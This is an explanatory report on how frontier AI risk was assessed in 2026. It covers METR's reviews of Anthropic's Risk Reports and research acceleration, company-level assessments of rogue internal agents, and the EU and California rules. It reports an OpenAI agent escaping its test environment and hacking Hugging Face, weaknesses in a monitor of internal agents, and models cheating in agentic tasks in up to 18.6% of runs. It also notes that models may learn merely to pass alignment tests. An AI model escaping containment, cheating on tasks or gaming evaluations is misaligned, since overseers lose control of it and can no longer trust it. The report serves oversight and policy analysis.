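In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the other two leading American developers, organised their reporting around individual models. OpenAI published a system card with each major release and used its Preparedness Framework to decide whether the model had reached "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind published model cards and, for some of its most capable models, longer reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" in several areas.

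These documents are more timely than a report that comes out twice a year, and unlike Anthropic's Risk Reports, they treat cyberattack as a main category. But they mainly assess whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. They don't add up the risk from everything the company is running, or regularly check whether past verdicts were right.

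## METR's outside assessments of AI companies

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports, so anyone who doubts a rating needs a second opinion from someone who has seen the evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published several such opinions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). However, AI companies do give it free access to their models.

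The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report with METR, which agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found more to disagree with when it assessed automated research.

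### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". Its models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of independent work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR (2026) published a review of this evidence in May.

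The lowest answer available to employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% had to pick the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had picked it, the result would have been compatible with a chance of almost 50%, so it could not have shown that the chance was very low.

Five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant. Four then said that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic thought this person had been answering a different one and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. As METR pointed out, the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The error matters, even though it concerns only one answer in 16, because that employee's first response had implied a higher risk.

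METR also thought that following up only with the more worried employees could bias the result, since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. The survey's wording could also have biased the result. Employees read in the opening line that the survey would help rule the next risk level in or out, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, based on its own controlled trials with software developers.

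A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic was trying to rule out only full automation. Progress could also speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people just chose the direction of research. Anthropic also assumed that AI would automate AI research before research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

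METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. But evidence from months of public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it never exists for a model that is only used internally. By May Anthropic also had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

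The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review without that criticism. METR also recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It wanted Anthropic to report other measures that would give earlier warning, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

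METR got data of that kind in the autumn and used it for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They didn't try out the unreleased models, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they didn't ask to.

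The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

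Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks whose results a computer can grade, and models are reaching the top scores on many of those. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with public models, whose research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

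The scores of unreleased models were probably the most useful information METR obtained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Including the newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a single jump.

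### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. The employees it interviewed disagreed about the causes. One said researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

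In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that it could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

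Cotra argues that progress depends on more than researchers' labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, algorithms must then improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten times because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

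That is close to the employees' figure of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence because the polls are the kind of self-report METR had distrusted in May, and the model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times the labour.

### Whether the July models crossed the threshold

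On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said no model had crossed it.

These two judgments are compatible because a doubled pace of AI progress is a warning of danger but does not cause a catastrophe by itself. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

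METR had also read the private version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public wording may have been literally true, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it, and only someone who had seen both versions could have discovered the difference.

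It is harder to say whether the models crossed the threshold. Cotra reads Anthropic's policy as requiring the company to compare the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has reached double that pace, but the company wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's comparison period may have been an unusually slow one for Anthropic. If an earlier sustained pace had been 20% faster (an invented figure), the 1.9-fold increase would shrink to about 1.6-fold. The estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would fall short even without this adjustment. METR's "plausible" therefore seems about right.

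### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence by category, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. In May, METR had asked Anthropic to report figures on algorithmic efficiency. By November, METR's staff had seen estimates of algorithmic progress, but the public had not seen them.

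The redactions especially affect the two findings that matter most for predicting whether progress will keep speeding up. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't see its reasons for the first finding or the details of its analysis for the second, so they have to trust METR on both.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is credible, since a detailed account of how to improve models twice as fast would be valuable to a competitor and might increase the risk if it spread. But the same evidence can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, and outsiders can judge the redactions only from METR's descriptions. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions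 made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let someone other than METR examine the material.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore can't show whether safety research's share of the company's resources grew or shrank as progress accelerated.

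### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR also assesses single models. In September METR (2026) summarised its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and METR had ten working days to run its own tests. Such an assessment can give a fair idea of a model's abilities, but the risk inside a company also depends on what its AI agents are allowed to access and who checks their work. Two companies could run equally capable agents and face very different risks if only one lets its agents change important systems unsupervised.

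METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the industry, by assessing each company as a whole and then combining the results. METR published the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concerns "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control.

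According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR organised its six main findings by means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public facts METR published, but had no editorial control. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

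The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March, so it was two months old when it appeared. A company-level assessment goes out of date in more ways than a model test does, because the company can change its agents' permissions or its monitoring without releasing anything. But a company-level assessment can also find problems that a model test would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

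### Embedded assessors

The companies' control over what METR publishes has varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Main evidence | Company's control over the text |
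|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February Risk Report | The report, supplementary documents and correspondence | Could veto or redact |
| May | AI agents at four companies | Tests of internal models and non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public facts |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Company data and a few tests | Could review and edit |
| October | Misalignment, August Risk Report | The internal report | Could veto or redact |
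| November | Research acceleration | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact |

Anthropic never used its veto and redacted nothing from the May and October reviews. It redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a company that shares little with its assessors has less to redact.

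Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The team has six people, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace. In Japan, 春夏冬 (2026) reported that the team can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto its published risk analyses. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive information. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

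In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if an assessment covers a model that staff are already using.

### How independent METR is

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank cannot remove its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre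 that hosts some of those employees. During the acceleration assessment, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Gyges is plainly right about authority. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it has less support, since METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate in May and publicly said in November that the company's August report was understated. The second criticism may have done Anthropic little harm, because the company was preparing to sell shares at the time and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

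Even a government auditor with full legal powers would face a problem that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants the evidence published so that other researchers can help develop standards. METR's work at Anthropic supports this concern. Its team had what it called unprecedented access to internal data, but its members still disagreed about how much Anthropic had sped up.

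## Assessment duties in European and US law

METR can examine AI companies from the inside only with their permission. But governments can require developers to assess catastrophic risks and report what they find, and the European Union and California have started to do so. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

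### The sequence in the EU Code

The AI Act only outlines these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, sets out the details. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text. A developer that signs the Code agrees to carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the European market.

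The developer begins by identifying the risks. It must always include these four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

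The developer must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes major accidents and concentration of power. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the risk might occur, and it chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

The developer then tests the model, gathers outside evidence such as incident records and forecasts, and builds a risk model of the paths that lead to harm. It uses this work to estimate the harm's probability and severity. The Code doesn't require numbers and gives "moderate" as an example of an acceptable estimate, so a one-word rating like Anthropic's "low" would apparently be enough.

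Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment and safeguards that fail. The 11-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters is the kind of failure this margin should cover. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

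Developers must define the tiers by capability and can add risk estimates. They must consider their estimates, but the decision could still depend mostly on test scores. The Code sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable or how many deaths would make a risk systemic. It also calls for a judgment on overall risk but gives no method for combining the separate risks.

### Reassessment after release

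The developer records its findings in a Model Report. It must repeat the assessment and update the report when it has good reason to think its argument that the risk is acceptable no longer holds. Such reasons include a serious incident or near miss, a major change in how people use the model, and evidence that the tests were misleading. The developer must finish the reassessment before releasing a material change to the model.

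A developer must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a model that qualifies as a safe reference.

A developer that releases a model in March and gives it control of users' computers in June must reassess the model before the June change. If the developer changes nothing, the six-month rule never requires an update, even if criminals spend the year learning to use the model. The developer then has to reassess only if it notices the change in use or some other sign that its argument has failed.

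The exemption for models at least as safe as a reference model depends partly on benchmark scores, which must be no higher than the reference model's apart from minor differences. The Code also requires that the developer know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. This requirement matters when the benchmarks are saturated, though it leaves much to the developer's judgment. But the reference model must itself have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, which makes it harder for a developer to justify a long series of small increases by comparing each model only with the last.

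### Enforcement in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its mandatory duties under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and worried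 that nobody there had the job of following the latest AI developments. By November, the Office was presenting a review of AI capabilities, incidents and automated research to an advisory forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, connects these requests to the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and to an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The companies had volunteered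 documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty may be that both happened during tests, while the Act imposes duties on companies for the models they put on the European market.

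In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of 6 December, it was still studying answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

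### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53 became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the threshold even if nobody died, so summaries that mention only deaths overstate it.

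The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude a lot of harm. If criminals closely direct an AI model through an attack that does $2 billion in damage, the attack probably doesn't count, because humans were supervising the model. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would do the same total damage, but not in a single incident, as the definition requires. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios all involve human attackers, so much of the harm SaferAI estimates could fall outside California's definition.

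### Frameworks, release reports and internal use

A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

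When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

A developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The statute doesn't define "reasonable". Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports follow a similar timetable but are public, while the summaries sent to the state are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

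Anthropic's pause in general releases makes this difference more important. A model that Anthropic uses but doesn't release requires neither a transparency report in California nor a new Model Report in Europe. The EU's AI Office would still learn something, because the Model Reports for released models must outline how more advanced models may differ, but the public has no right to see that outline.

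California's penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million.

### How the two sets of rules compare

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios | Four compulsory risks, plus others the developer identifies | Weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and evasion of control, above the damage threshold |
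| What triggers reassessment | Release, material change, incidents or new doubts; six-monthly updates for top models, with exceptions | Release or substantial modification; regular summaries for internal use |
| Who sees the result | AI Office sees the full report; public may see a summary | Public sees summaries for released models; state sees summaries for internal use |
| What method | "State of the art", with numbers optional | The developer's own published framework |

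In the blackout scenario used to illustrate PRA for AI, grid staff follow an AI system's bad advice and about 1,000 people die. The death toll is far above California's threshold, but SB 53 doesn't cover the scenario because the system hasn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. The scenario doesn't fall under the EU's four compulsory risks either, but a developer that follows the Code must at least consider major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure when drawing up its list of risks.

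The definitions of a reportable incident differ in a similar way. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, and the developer must report it within 15 days. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone probably doesn't qualify, unless the damage reaches the catastrophic threshold or the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

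Europe also requires more outside checking. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless they can't find any or the model meets the exemption for similarly safe models. In California, a developer only has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how much they were involved.

### "State of the art" without an agreed method

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimating risk. Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Jackson and colleagues found a lack of consensus, so this definition is little help to a developer choosing a way to model risk. SB 53 has the same problem because it asks developers how they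 incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

In a hypothetical example, three developers assess the same model's cyber risk. One uses PRA for AI and reports a risk level of 5. Another uses SaferAI's formula and reports $54 million in expected annual harm. The third reviews the evidence and calls the risk "moderate". The Code allows all three formats, and each developer could argue that its method was state of the art. The AI Office couldn't tell from the results alone that all three had assessed the same model.

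The requirement also makes it harder to compare one developer's reports over time. A developer that keeps its method fixed can show whether the risk has changed, but it may fall behind the state of the art. If it adopts a better method, some of the change in its estimate will come from the new method. The Code requires a log of what changed and why, but it doesn't require the developer to apply both the old and new methods in one report, which would show how much of the change came from the method and how much from the risk itself.

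Writing a particular method into the rules is risky because the method can become outdated. If the Code had required Cybench scores in 2025, it would probably already be relying on a saturated test. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Signatories must be able to justify their choice of state-of-the-art methods if the Office asks. The Office could use those answers to develop a clearer standard, but other developers would learn of its decisions only if it published them.

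### How company frameworks score

Both sets of rules rely heavily on frameworks that the companies write themselves. In December 2025, a team from SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

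| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification, which includes risk modelling, had the lowest median score. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The best available practices were weakest in risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed. The low scores are consistent with the view of CSET, a think tank, that the EU's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

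The team scored whether a commitment was present in the document, but did not check whether the commitment was any good or whether the company kept it. A company that did excellent risk modelling without promising to do so would therefore have scored badly. The criteria reward the kind of quantitative modelling that SaferAI promotes, and they come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the evaluation. Other experts might weight them differently. The scores are a year old, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times since.

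Vague commitments are a particular problem under California's SB 53, which lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". The law may even encourage vagueness, since a company that commits to a precise threshold takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers leaves less room for vagueness, at least for the four compulsory risks.

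### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. According to the report, SB 53 has inspired similar rules in Illinois and in New York (the RAISE Act).

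So far, SB 53 relies more on trust in companies than on verification of their claims. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers and requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years. But it neither provides for state officials to test models nor requires outside audits. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

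A year after the law passed, California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't require that report to include anything from the summaries of internal use.

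## How finely to divide a risk and how often to reassess it

The EU lets developers decide how many scenarios to write, and California lets them propose their own schedule for reporting on internal use. Assessors in the other cases faced similar choices and made them very differently.

| Case | Harm | Domain | Actor | Incentive | Model type | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Six levels on several scales | About 60 aspects | Only in written scenarios | No field | The system under assessment | Scheduled, and after major changes |
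| Cyber risk models | Mostly money | Cyberattack only | Five levels of skill and resources | Assumed from actor and method | None | When new test scores or evidence arrive |
| Delphi study | Five levels in ten areas | 24 risks | Seven kinds, rated for exposure and responsibility | Only the race between developers or states | None | Once, in 2025 |
| LEAP and AIRO | Deaths or money, at several levels | A few broad causes | None | None | None | Repeated surveys; weekly for AIRO |
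| *Dark Speculation* | Money | Varies by scenario | Named in each scenario | Up to the writers | Up to the writers | Continuous rounds (proposed) |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Words such as "low" | Four threat models | Weapons groups, by resources | A little, for novel weapons | Released and internal-only | Every three to six months, plus triggers |
| METR's assessments | Mostly words | Loss of control and automated research | AI agents inside companies | Motives of AI agents | Released and internal-only | Irregular so far |
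| EU and California rules | No figure in the EU; over 50 dead or badly hurt, or $1 billion, in California | Four risks in the EU; three kinds of act in California | Little | None | Different duties for release and internal use | Release, major changes and incidents; some regular updates |

Incentives get the least attention. METR asks why an AI agent might go rogue, and the Delphi panel rated the race to build AI, but none of the eight has a systematic way to record what human attackers want.

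This omission probably matters, because Anthropic's figures for novel weapons suggest that assessors don't know much more about attackers' motives than about their abilities. The company's range for the chance that a group tries to make such a weapon is as wide as its range for the chance of success, so motive adds as much uncertainty to the result as skill does. Yet most testing is about skill, presumably because a developer can test its own model but not a terrorist group. One easy improvement would be to write each threat scenario twice, once with an attacker who has a reason to hold back and once with one who doesn't, and ask the experts about both.

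### Why the type of model matters

The model type column also lacks detail. Several cases don't distinguish between types of AI, and open-weight models get little separate attention anywhere in the table, although an assessor needs different evidence for each type.

Most leading models are hosted, meaning people use them through a service the developer controls. The developer can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model, so an assessor needs to know how well the safeguards hold and how quickly the developer notices misuse. Reassessing a hosted model after release is worthwhile because the developer can still act on the result.

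When a model is only used internally, there is little risk of misuse by the public, and the main questions are what staff allow the model to do and who checks its work. The assessment also has to cover theft of the model, and it has to come before internal use begins, since there may never be a release date to prompt one.

An open-weight model needs the most cautious assessment at release. The assessor has to judge the model roughly as if it had no safeguards, and consider what people will do with copies of it over many years, using tools that don't exist yet. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total chance is 0.1% if its developer hosts it and retires it after a year, but about 1% if it is open-weight and people use it for ten years. This assumes a constant yearly chance, which might fall as defences improve or rise as people find new uses. A later reassessment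 can help defenders prepare, but it can't undo the release.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, comes closer to this division than most. By early December 2026 it had 78 reports, one for each model release, and labelled the newest by whether the model's weights were open or closed. Some of its scores measure how well safeguards resist people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. These scores are useful for a hosted model but of little use for an open-weight copy that runs without the developer's safeguards. The tracker covers released models, so it can't be used to assess internal-only ones. Its four catastrophic risk areas are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and they don't include cyberattack.

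Differences within a type can be large too. Gray Swan tested how often three closed-weight models cheat when acting as agents on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The two Gemini models are both from Google, and their reports are dated six days apart. An assessor who tested only one of the three and applied the result to all "hosted models" would have been badly wrong about the others.

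The types also affect one another. Wisakanto and colleagues cite evidence that open models are only slightly behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability may soon spread from a hosted model to models that anyone can copy. A developer's claim that its safeguards keep an ability contained may then be useful only briefly, even if the safeguards work.

### What finer division gains

Experts find narrow questions easier to answer. To estimate the yearly damage from ransomware, they have to think about criminals, software, companies and police at once, but they have much less to consider when asked about one step of one attack. Murray and colleagues add that narrow questions are easier to match to AI tests, because most of those tests measure narrow skills.

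Finer division also exposes bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers usually fail. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 80%, 60% and 2%. The whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. An AI system that makes the first step certain to succeed raises that to only 1.2%, but one that raises the last step to 20% raises it to almost 10%. A developer that has all three figures, rather than only the 1%, knows to test for help with the last step and to put its safeguards there.

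Dividing a risk into separate estimates also makes mistakes easier for reviewers to catch. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities with the reasons for each, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The specialist objected to all three. This was one person reviewing one scenario, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found the same errors in a single overall estimate.

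In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested on 280 people whether breaking questions down improves the answers. Splitting a question into parts to be multiplied made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate for more familiar quantities. Catastrophic risk looks like the kind of question where splitting should help, although the researchers could look up the right answers and their subjects generally knew something about each part, neither of which is true of most steps on the way to an AI catastrophe.

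Coarse categories also have drawbacks. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise developers' safety policies for reducing complicated risks to a few broad levels, which makes it hard to distinguish degrees of danger or notice an unexpected danger. Anthropic's "low" for novel weapons, for example, covered a 400-fold range.

### What it costs

The number of combinations grows quickly. Murray and colleagues listed attackers, targets and methods that could be combined in 560 ways, and modelled nine scenarios. A panel of human experts can need up to a month of part-time work for each scenario. At that rate, one panel would take almost 47 years to assess all 560 combinations, which cover only cyberattack.

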